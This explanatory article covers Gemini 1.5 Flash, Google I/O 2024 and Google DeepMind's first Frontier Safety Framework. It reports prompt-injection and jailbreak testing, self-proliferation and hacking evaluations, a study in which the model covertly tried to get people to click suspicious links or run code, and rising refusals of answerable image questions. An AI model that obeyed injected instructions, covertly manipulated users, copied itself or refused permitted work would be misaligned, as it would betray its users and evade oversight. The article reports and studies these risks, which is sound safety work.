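# Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google I/O 2024 and the first Frontier Safety Framework

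## May 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, the updated 1.5 Pro and Project Astra

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. On 14 May 2024, at its annual developer conference Google I/O, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, and an improved version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could hold a spoken conversation about whatever its user pointed a camera at. On 17 May, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's first protocol for detecting and mitigating severe risks from its future models. Governments met at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). On the first day, leading AI companies agreed to the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier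 AI Safety Commitments* (2024).

### The models before May 2024

Google launched Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) described three sizes in *Introducing Gemini*: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use, and Nano, which ran on a phone. All three were multimodal, meaning that Google had trained them from the start on images, audio and video as well as text. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed in mid-February 2024. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra with less computing power. Its main novelty, though, was how much material it could take in.

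Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of data such as a short word, part of a long word or a fragment of an image. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the user's question, any attached files and the conversation so far. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens. Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, reported that the team had originally aimed for 128,000 in the next version, then reached 1 million, and 10 million in research. A million tokens is roughly an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or 700,000 words. One of Google's demonstrations used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Researchers put a Kalamang grammar manual into the window, and 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same manual.

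Developers usually describe a new model in a technical report, which covers its design, training and test results at length, or in a model card, which briefly summarizes its intended uses, limits and main scores. Either may include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack. By May 2024, Google DeepMind had built a suite of these tests and tried it on its own models, as Dragan and colleagues noted. Google included results for 1.5 Pro in the revised technical report it issued alongside the I/O announcements.

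### How Gemini 1.5 Flash worked

Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash because some customers wanted faster answers and lower prices than 1.5 Pro could offer, according to *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (Hassabis, 2024). Google aimed Flash at high-volume work such as summarizing, captioning, chat and extracting data from long documents.

Flash and Pro differ in architecture. Both are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which each token passes through a stack of layers. Pro is a sparse mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, or experts, and the model routes each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation per token, though the chips must still hold every expert in memory. Flash is dense, so it uses all of its weights (the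 numbers that training adjusts) to process every token. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opened his review, *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024), by describing both models as mixtures of experts, and a reader corrected him in the comments. The passage he quotes from Google's report describes Pro as a mixture of experts and Flash as "a transformer decoder model" (a decoder generates text one token at a time). Gradient Flow's *Gemini 1.5 Technical Report* also describes Flash as dense.

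Google also rearranged the inside of each layer. A standard layer has two parts: attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. Leaving out some normalization steps, a standard layer turns its input x into an output y in sequence:

h = x + Attention(x), then y = h + Feedforward(h)

In Flash the two parts work from the same input at the same time:

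y = x + Attention(x) + Feedforward(x)

The feedforward network can now start before attention finishes, which suits Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and shortens the delay before an answer.

The third ingredient was distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In ordinary training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the text is "she put the kettle on the" and the next word is "hob", ordinary training raises the probability of "hob" and treats "stove" and "giraffe" as equally wrong.

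With distillation the larger model, known as the teacher, reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, perhaps 50% for "stove", 30% for "hob" and almost nothing for "giraffe". The smaller model, the student, adjusts its weights to match that whole list. Writing p(v) for the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) for the student's, training minimizes

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

summed over the vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case where p gives all its weight to the one token that occurred. The student copies none of the teacher's weights. It receives a richer target at each position, including which alternatives were nearly right, and so tends to end up better than a model of the same size that learned from the text alone.

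Flash was distilled "online" from a teacher model, 1.5 Pro, which usually means that the teacher computes its probabilities while the student trains. Storing them beforehand takes a great deal of space when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) later described a compromise for the next generation of small models, which was to keep only k of the teacher's probabilities at each position. This still multiplied the storage and data traffic by k, but the team judged the gain in quality worth it.

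Flash is cheap to serve because it is small. Generating a token takes a pass through the model's weights, so fewer weights mean less arithmetic and less memory. The teacher is used only during training. Distillation improves a small model's quality enough that it can do work that would otherwise need a bigger one. Google gave no parameter count (the number of weights) for Flash.

How much quality Flash kept is harder to determine. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, put it roughly level with 1.0 Ultra. Mowshowitz thought user votes placed it somewhat below Ultra, but that its speed and cost more than made up the difference. Flash lost the least in long-context ability. It found a planted item in two million tokens every time in text and about 99% of the time in audio. That is a weak test, which The Decoder, in *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market*,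 compared to pressing Ctrl+F. But Flash also scored close to Pro on the harder task of picking out a particular item from several similar ones, and Mowshowitz concluded that the ability did not depend on model size.

### Prices, updates to 1.5 Pro and early rankings

Verdict reported that Flash cost $0.35 per million input tokens and $1.05 per million output tokens at launch. Google cut both prices sharply in August (*Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*) and cut the price of 1.5 Pro in October (*Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, 2024). It also introduced a model smaller than Flash (*Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is now production ready*). The table gives prices per million tokens for prompts under 128,000 tokens.

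| Model | Earlier price (input / output) | New price (input / output) | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | $0.35 / $1.05 | $0.075 / $0.30 | 12 August 2024 |
| 1.5 Pro | $3.50 / $10.50 | $1.25 / about $5 | 1 October 2024 |
| 1.5 Flash-8B | none | $0.0375 / $0.15 | 14 October 2024 |

The last figure for 1.5 Pro follows from Google's stated 52% cut. The developer Simon Willison, whose weblog lists the other dollar prices for Pro, gives $2.50, which does not match a 52% cut. Competition explains much of the fall. *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop* (Willison, 2024), published in August, described a pricing war among small models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at $0.15 for input and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku at $0.25.

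Apart from a larger context window, the changes to 1.5 Pro were incremental. Google doubled the window to two million tokens for developers who joined a waitlist, enough for about two hours of video or 1.4 million words, according to Engadget's *Google I/O 2024* (2024). Hassabis also claimed better code generation, logical reasoning, planning, and image and audio understanding. The benchmarks in the revised report support his claims about text and images but not audio. The Decoder counted wins over 1.0 Ultra on 16 of 19 text tests and 18 of 21 vision tests. Mowshowitz noticed that the February version of 1.5 Pro still beat the May version in the report's audio comparison, and that Google had not explained why.

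Those were Google's own tests. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, soon ranked 1.5 Pro second, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Flash ninth. The research group Epoch AI, in *Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024)*, placed Flash seventh of the 58 models it tracked at release, but 183rd of 242 by 2026.

Google has since retired both models. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed retirement dates of 24 May 2025 for the first stable versions and 24 September 2025 for the updated ones. Google kept the Flash name, and by October 2026 it was moving developers to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

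### Project Astra: the demonstration and what followed

Astra stands for "advanced seeing and talking responsive agent". Google's engineers were trying to get the response time down to that of a conversation, which is difficult when the input is live video. Hassabis outlined their method in three steps:

1. The system encodes video frames continuously, as they arrive, so that most of the processing is done before the user asks anything.
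2. It merges the encoded frames with the user's speech into a single timeline of events.
3. It caches the timeline, that is, keeps it in fast storage, so that it can look up an earlier moment without processing the video again.

In Google's video, a user walked through the company's London office with a phone, asking Astra about a loudspeaker, some code on a whiteboard and the view from a window. She then asked where she had left her glasses, and Astra correctly told her. As Engadget pointed out, she had not mentioned the glasses before, so the answer must have come from stored video. She put them on, and Astra continued the conversation using a camera in the frame.

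Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page said the company had filmed all its demonstrations in real time and in one continuous take, on a Pixel phone or prototype glasses. That rules out splicing but doesn't show how many takes Google recorded, how often Astra gave wrong answers or how far back its memory went.

Much of what Google showed that day was not yet available to the public. Developers in more than 200 countries and territories could immediately try Flash and 1.5 Pro in a preview with the one-million-token window, and Velloso and Woodward (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*, promised a general release in June. Astra had no public version. Google said only that some of its capabilities would come to the Gemini app "later this year" (Fortune, 2024).

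The demonstration's main features took longer to reach users. In December 2024 Google moved Astra to its newer Gemini 2.0 model but still limited it to a small group of testers, according to Heise's *Project Astra*. In March 2025 Tom's Guide expected the first features to reach paying users of Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, later that month (*Project Astra*, 2025). By I/O in May 2025, Gemini Live had Astra's camera and screen sharing for all Android users, with iPhones to follow, according to Google (2025). Memory and computer control were still limited to testers at that point, according to Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*.

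Astra itself never became a product. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind still called it a research prototype, available to a limited number of trusted testers. These included blind and low-vision users, for whom it described their surroundings. Google opened orders for the glasses, which have cameras and Gemini built in, on 12 November 2026 (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, found them polished, but they had no display and he was unsure why he would buy them.

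### What Google said about safety at I/O

Google's launch posts for Gemini 1.0 and for the first 1.5 Pro each had a section on safety. The Gemini 1.0 post, from December 2023, mentioned research into cyber-offense, persuasion and autonomy, and testing by outside experts. Hassabis's post of 14 May had no such section and referred readers to the technical report for more about the models.

Google put its safety announcements in a separate post that day, *Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI* (Ibrahim and Manyika, 2024). The post described "AI-assisted red teaming". Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and Google was training AI agents to compete with one another at finding prompts that produce bad outputs. Google also extended SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated images and audio, to text and video, and promised to release the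 text version as open source. Much of the rest of the post covered education tools. *100 things we announced at I/O 2024* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024) has a similar mix, with three of the eight entries under "Responsible AI progress" about safeguards and five about learning tools.

These measures deal with harmful outputs and fake or unlabelled media. None of the posts included results from a dangerous-capability evaluation or mentioned the framework that Google DeepMind published three days later.

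Astra received even less attention. An assistant that films continuously and stores what it sees poses privacy problems that a text model does not, such as recording people who walk past the camera. Neither the launch post nor the project's page in 2024 included a safety assessment. In May 2025 Google cited a large research project on the ethics of advanced AI assistants in general. In spring 2026 the Astra page had one sentence on safety, in which Google DeepMind recognized its responsibility and said it aimed to prioritize safety and security.

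## What the revised Gemini 1.5 report said about safety

Google roughly doubled the length of its technical report on the 1.5 models for I/O. According to Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, the version of 25 April 2024 had 77 pages and the new one had 153, with the same title and no version number. Much of the new material covered Flash, mathematics and instruction following, but Google also expanded the safety section. When Mowshowitz reviewed the first version in *The One and a Half Gemini*, he found little in its safety section beyond a statement that Google had followed its procedure. In May, Google described the procedure step by step and gave results, which Mowshowitz reviewed in order in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*.

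### From impact assessment to release

Google began with an impact assessment, in which staff list the benefits and harms a model might bring. For Gemini 1.0, the harms included hateful or sexual outputs, risks to children and use in surveillance. For 1.5, Google pointed to the longer context window but thought the risks had mostly stayed the same, and Mowshowitz agreed. But he thought the process lacked an earlier step, in which the developer predicts what the new model will be able to do, so that it knows which impacts to assess and gets a warning if the model turns out much more capable than expected.

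Google then set content policies that barred child sexual abuse material, personal information that could lead to harm, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous or malicious content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. It also wanted the model to help the user, refusing only when no answer could meet the user's goal within the policies, and to word any refusal neutrally, without guessing at the user's motives. Mowshowitz found the policies reasonable, though stricter than he would like on sexual content and harassment. The aim for refusals didn't match his experience, in which Gemini refused requests without explaining why.

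For safety, Google first filtered and tagged the training data. After the main training run, it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the feedback step, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Where the model answered harmfully or refused a harmless request, Google generated corrected examples with a technique inspired by Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model revises answers according to written principles. Mowshowitz considered this adequate for 2024 but not for much stronger models, and noted that Google described no monitoring during training.

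Three kinds of testing followed: red teaming, tests by outside groups, and assurance evaluations. Google staff outside the development team run the assurance evaluations, using data withheld from that team so that a model can't pass by having trained on the test. These evaluations check for both dangerous capabilities and the behavior Google wants.

Finally, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the model and Google handed it to its product teams. A year later, *Gemini 2.5* described the Council's role more fully. The Council comments on early ethics and safety assessments during development, then reviews the assurance results and "informs release decisions". That wording does not make clear whether the Council can block a release.

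### Refusals, prompt injection and memorized data

Google used automatic classifiers instead of human raters to count policy violations. This saves a great deal of time, but any systematic error in the classifiers will carry over into the results unless people check samples. Mowshowitz reported that toxicity ratings fell sharply, and he accepted that 1.5 Pro and Flash were harder to push into forbidden answers than any earlier Google model. He was less impressed by their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. He thought the improvement would deter ordinary users, but he expected a skilled jailbreaker to break 1.5 Pro within an hour.

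The models also refused more questions about images. In similar tests on Gemini 1.0, Google had asked about people in photographs. Some questions could be answered from the picture, but others, such as how educated the person was, could not. A good model refuses only the second kind. As Mowshowitz read the figures, 1.5 Pro's refusals rose by 7% on the unanswerable questions and by 60% on the answerable ones, so most of the change was for the worse. He wasn't certain of Google's definitions, however, and without the base rates a 60% rise could mean many extra refusals or only a few.

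Prompt injection was a more serious weakness. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads for a user, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's messages. Google attacked its models with handwritten templates and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the injections and keeps the most effective ones. Mowshowitz concluded that both generations of Gemini were highly vulnerable, which worried him because Google was encouraging people to connect Gemini to Gmail. He credited Google for publishing the result and admitting it had a lot of work to do.

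Google also tried a known attack meant to make a model recite its training data. The attack succeeded about 0.17% of the time, and most of the recovered text was generic and harmless. Google noted that a longer context window makes the attack more likely to succeed. Mowshowitz replied that a longer window should also make each attempt more expensive.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations of 1.5 Pro

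The assurance evaluations included tests of five dangerous capabilities: self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, finding vulnerabilities in code, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) knowledge, and persuasion. Google restated most of the scores that summer in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. That report gives 56% for self-proliferation milestones, the same figure as in Mowshowitz's review.

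| Test | 1.0 Ultra | 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proliferation: milestones passed | 16 of 45 (36%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| Self-proliferation: tasks completed end to end | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hacking: InterCode-CTF (easiest set) | 28 of 76 (37%) | 62 of 76 (82%) |
| Hacking: Google's own challenges | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hacking: Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Finding vulnerabilities: DiverseVul | 54% | 58% |
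| Finding vulnerabilities: SecretPatch | 74% | 67% |
| Persuasion: participants who felt a personal connection | 69% | 82% |
| Persuasion: participants who clicked a suspicious link | 18% | 36% |

Self-proliferation means that an AI agent copies itself to other machines and acquires the resources, such as computing power, to keep the copies running. The ten tasks included installing a Bitcoin wallet, which was the easiest, and setting up a language model on a cloud server. Google divided each task into milestones and also tested the model on the milestones separately.

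1.5 Pro passed more than half of the milestones and yet completed no task, largely because the chances of failure compound. The tasks had four or five milestones on average. If a model has a 56% chance at each of five steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, its chance of completing all five is

0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055

or 5.5%. At 1.0 Ultra's rate of 36%, it would be 0.6%. A model with a 5.5% chance at each of ten tasks would fail all ten about 57% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model could never succeed. Mowshowitz remarked that with enough attempts the results could get interesting. On the same assumptions, 20 attempts at one task would give at least one success about 68% of the time.

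Those assumptions may be too generous. The 56% is the share of milestones that 1.5 Pro passed, so it could equally describe a model that always passes 25 milestones and never passes the other 20. Such a model could repeat a task forever without finishing it. But on two of the ten tasks, 1.5 Pro passed every milestone and still didn't complete the whole task, which is some evidence that it was unreliable as well as unable to do some steps.

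Google had a second measure of partial progress, which Mary Phuong, who works on these evaluations, explained in *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024). A human expert helps the model whenever it gets stuck, and the researchers count the help in bits. Choosing the best of N suggestions from the model counts as log₂ N bits, so choosing one of eight counts as 3. If the expert has to supply the step, the help counts as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the expert's solution. The researchers hope this number will fall smoothly over time and so help predict when a model will need no help. In the *Gemma 2* figures, the help needed for all ten tasks fell 15%, from 13,026 bits for 1.0 Ultra to 11,046 for 1.5 Pro, a much smaller change than the milestone scores suggest.

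The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. 1.5 Pro did far better than 1.0 Ultra on the easiest set but barely better on the harder ones. This fits Google's findings on Gemini 1.0, which could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with ones that needed longer exploration and planning. In the vulnerability tests, models had to judge whether a piece of code was flawed or whether a change to it fixed a security problem. 1.5 Pro scored between 51% and 60% on four of the five sets, not far above guessing, and did worse than 1.0 Ultra on two of the three sets that both models took.

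Mowshowitz reported nothing worrying on CBRN knowledge. Google had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 1.0, for which experts graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Gemma 2* has no CBRN scores for 1.5 Pro.

Persuasion produced the most mixed results. Google ran four studies with human participants:

- In "Charm Offensive", the model chatted with people as if catching up with an old friend. 1.5 Pro beat 1.0 Ultra on every quality that participants rated, including trustworthiness.
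- In "Hidden Agenda", the model posed as a learning assistant while secretly trying to get people to click a suspicious link, find an email address or run obscure code. 1.5 Pro did better than 1.0 Ultra on the link and the code and worse on the address.
- In "Money Talks", the model asked people to donate part of a £20 bonus. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, with no significant difference between talking to a model and talking to nobody.
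- In "Web of Lies", the model argued for true or false answers to simple factual questions. 1.5 Pro moved people towards the truth about as well as a human did, but was much worse than a human at convincing them of something false.

Mowshowitz wrote that 1.5 Pro had done worse than 1.0 Ultra on all of these except Charm Offensive. The *Gemma 2* figures don't support this for Hidden Agenda, and the two models' results in Web of Lies are within each other's margin of error. He also noticed that Google was testing persuasion although its new Frontier Safety Framework had no threshold for it.

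Google ran the tests only on text, although the models also took images, audio and video. It had tested Gemini 1.0 for situational awareness, meaning whether a model could notice and alter the systems around it, but did not list this among the tests of 1.5 Pro.

Google also did not report any dangerous-capability evaluations of Flash. Flash was weaker than Pro and was distilled from it, so Pro's scores were probably an upper limit. But Flash cost a tenth as much per token, so an attacker could make more attempts for the same money. The largest Gemma 2 model gives a rough idea of how Flash might have done, since their Chatbot Arena ratings were similar (1218 for Gemma and 1227 for Flash). According to *Gemma 2*, that model passed 22 of the 45 milestones and solved 34 of the 76 easiest hacking challenges.

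### Testing by outside groups

Google gave outside groups several weeks of black-box access to 1.5 Pro, so they could send it prompts and read its answers but could not examine or change its weights. They could also turn the safety filters down or off. The groups chose their own tests and wrote their own reports, and Google DeepMind then rated the severity of what they found. They tested a February 2024 version, so their results don't cover Flash or the changes Google made to Pro by May.

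Google published little of what the testers found. Mowshowitz summarized the findings in a few lines: some complaints about how the model represented different groups of people, nothing important on CBRN, and small gains in cyber capability. In his outline of Google's procedure, he wrote "Where are the results?" beside red teaming, external evaluations and assurance evaluations, though Google did report the assurance results in some detail later on.

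AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, from the same month, makes the more basic objection that Google gave the outside groups only a safety-trained model and did not let them train it further. Refusals may hide what a model can do, and anyone who stole the weights could remove those refusals with more training, so testers need at least as much freedom to rule out that danger. Even so, this was the only recent case AI Lab Watch could find of a leading company giving an outside evaluator access before release. Google did not name the groups, though they apparently included the UK's AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that its external testers included "a government body", again without naming it.

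### How much the tests ruled out

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), safety researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They were judging their own team's work, but the logic is sound within its limits. Phuong said the tests were easier than what a model would have to do before drastic action was justified. A model that fails an easy hacking test is very unlikely to manage a real attack on a well-defended system.

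This reasoning only works while models keep failing. 1.5 Pro already scored 82% on the easiest hacking challenges, so that set was nearly useless for ruling anything out, and the reassurance came from the two harder sets. The published scores may also have been too low. Phuong said that when her colleagues deliberately tried to get better results from the models, they gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. If the milestone rate rose by that proportion, from 56% to about 73%, the chance of completing five steps in a row would rise from 5.5% to about 20%.

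Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies' safety work, was happy with Google's. He considered the testing robust for a model of about GPT-4's level, where he saw small gains for almost any activity and "nothing actively scary". He was confident partly because of what people already knew about similar models, and he doubted the same process would be enough for much more capable ones.

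## The first Frontier Safety Framework, 17 May 2024

Three days after I/O, Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a seven-page safety plan for much more capable models. Under the framework, the company defines the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models often enough to get a warning before they have those capabilities, and responds to a warning with stronger protections.

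Two other AI companies already had similar policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. By September 2024 only one more company, Magic, had followed, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Google DeepMind's framework covered all of Google, which had many products running on its models. Shah and colleagues considered this the main difference from the other two.

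### Seven critical capability levels

A critical capability level is a level of capability at which, without mitigation, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set the levels, Google DeepMind traced the main ways a model could cause harm in a risky domain and worked out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. It included capabilities that a model could gain through foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that connects a model to tools and lets it work as an agent).

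| Domain | Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement 1 | Significantly help an expert (PhD or above) develop new biological threats that could cause a severe incident |
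| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Machine learning R&D 1 | Significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
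| Machine learning research | Machine learning R&D 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

The first of the two cybersecurity levels is about the cost and scale of attacks on poorly defended organizations, which people with little expertise can already carry out. The second is about amateurs becoming able to carry out attacks that still take a lot of skill, such as those on power grids and similar targets.

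The danger from AI research is less direct. A model at the first level would fit three years of improvements in algorithms into one, and a malicious group could use it to build systems with the other dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind thought the second level might lead to "hyperbolic growth" in what AI can do. A quantity growing exponentially (dx/dt = kx) always takes the same time to double, while in the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth (dx/dt = kx²) each doubling takes half as long as the one before. AI progress might follow such a curve for a while if each improved model sped up the next improvement.

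All seven levels concern misuse by people, including the one for autonomy. Google DeepMind left for future work the risk of AI systems acting against humans of their own accord. It also deferred chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which its existing tests already covered. Rohin Shah, who helped develop the framework, said the team began with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

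Dragan and colleagues described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025. Neither the framework nor the announcement named a Gemini model, so neither showed how close 1.5 Pro was to any of the levels.

### Early warning evaluations and the safety buffer

An early warning evaluation is a test designed so that a model passes it some time before reaching a critical capability level. A pass is therefore a sign that the model may be approaching that level. Google DeepMind aimed to run these tests for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

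Effective compute is one measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same performance from half the computation, it doubles effective compute without any new chips. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer who increases both by the same factor needs a factor of

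√6 ≈ 2.45

to use six times the computation. If better algorithms supply part of the rise, the model grows less.

The interval determines how early the warning must come. Suppose Google tests a model at effective compute C. It may not test again until the model reaches 6C, so the test at C must set off the warning if the model could reach a critical capability level before then. Google DeepMind called this margin a safety buffer.

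The buffer guarantees a warning, but it may come only shortly before a model reaches the level. If the level lies at 7C, the tests at C need not give a warning, because there will be another round at 6C. That round must give the warning, but the level is then only another 17% of effective compute away. To be sure of more time, Google would have to test more often or make the tests easier to pass than the rule requires.

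Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and OpenAI after every twofold rise. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, Google's sixfold interval would trigger two rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and OpenAI's six. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), thought a factor of six was "at best pushing it". All three companies assumed that capabilities improve smoothly as compute grows, and a longer interval relies more heavily on that assumption. Mowshowitz welcomed the three-month rule but doubted that elapsed time was a reliable measure of how much fine-tuning had changed a model.

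Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, noticed that Google DeepMind had not mentioned testing models after release, when users may find better prompts or scaffolding. Shah replied that the three-month rule was meant to cover this and that the wording was poor. Stein-Perlman added the correction to his post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024).

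Google DeepMind did not describe the tests or say what score would count as a pass. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, called the document light on technical detail and wrote that nobody yet knew whether the technology could make it work. Dragan and colleagues pointed to a separate paper that described some of the company's methods and included expert forecasters' predictions about future capabilities.

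### Security, deployment and the option to pause

The third step is mitigation. Security mitigations protect a model's weights from theft, and deployment mitigations stop users from reaching or misusing a dangerous capability. Security matters because a thief can strip out the safeguards and then run the model cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Gemini Ultra and puts the cost of running a stolen frontier model below half a cent per thousand tokens.

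Google DeepMind defined five levels of security and compared four of them with RAND's own scale, citing an earlier version of RAND's study.

| Security level | Main measures | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the most valuable models, and records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
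| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | No access to raw weights by one person acting alone, except in the core research team or for a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Hardened, closely logged workstations for anyone who still has such access | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Generally no human access to the weights, and chips that protect data while processing it | 5 |

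RAND defined its levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Google's levels match RAND's only loosely. RAND's final benchmark for level 3 includes requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access to weights, while at Google's level 1 an employee could still have access alone.

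Stein-Perlman was surprised that level 0 was called "status quo", because he had assumed that Google was already at about level 2 or 3. Mowshowitz thought it "utterly bonkers" for a leading laboratory to be at level 0, and said he would accept level 2 for models like 1.5 Pro. Shah answered that the table covered only measures that would add to Google's existing protection. Google already had some of the measures RAND recommended for level 3, including a program against insider threats and advanced red teaming. Level 0 therefore understates Google's security, but outsiders cannot tell from the table by how much.

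The four deployment levels run as follows:

- Level 0 is the status quo, with ordinary safety training and filters against general misuse.
- Level 1 adds safeguards against the particular dangerous capability, such as detecting misuse and responding to it, with periodic red teaming.
- Level 2 requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google would set a target for how well the safeguards must hold up and release the model only after a red team had shown that they met it. It would also monitor large-scale use inside the company.
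- Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can reach the capability at all. Google DeepMind called the technical means for this an open research problem.

The level numbers do not correspond across the tables, so a model at "Autonomy level 1" does not automatically need level 1 security or deployment mitigations. Google DeepMind didn't say which levels it would need and planned to work that out later. When a model passed its early warning evaluations, the company would write a response plan based on the results, the capability and how it meant to deploy the model. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should weigh benefits against risks, since stronger protections could slow innovation and reduce access.

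If a model set off a warning before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind wrote, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". One such protocol was a more precise early warning evaluation, so the company could respond to a warning by building a better test and continue if that test showed the model was further from dangerous capabilities. That is reasonable if the first test was crude, but the company would design the new test, run it and benefit from the result.

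Whichever option it chose, Google DeepMind wanted security in place before a model reached a critical capability level, and deployment mitigations before it released such a model. The order makes sense because weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. But the framework had no table matching capabilities to protections, so the company could decide what was "appropriate" after a model had triggered a warning.

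OpenAI and Anthropic had written firmer rules than Google's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the three companies' policies. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, after mitigation, was "medium" or lower. Anthropic committed to pausing if its ability to build larger models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause.

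### Criticisms and replies

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that the framework contained no commitments. Google DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He found the details about testing reasonable, but thought a company deserved little credit for describing plans it could drop. He also doubted that anyone could commit to this document, because it did not tie any test result to a particular protection. His description is closer to the text than that of METR, which counted the framework among three sets of "detailed public commitments".

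Shah did not dispute the point, but replied that Google DeepMind preferred to try the framework out first and fix any problems, since the science was young and best practice would change. He was glad that the company's leaders thought carefully about which commitments to make. He pointed out that his team was already running evaluations, including those in the Gemini 1.5 report. Shah and colleagues repeated this argument later in 2024, writing that "what we care about is whether the work is actually done". They made it a priority for later versions to match capability levels to mitigations.

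The tests of Gemini 1.5 show that Google DeepMind was doing the second step without a formal promise. They reveal little about the third step, because the company did not think any model was near a critical capability level. Google had not yet faced a choice between keeping its commitment and releasing a valuable product on time, which is when a commitment matters most.

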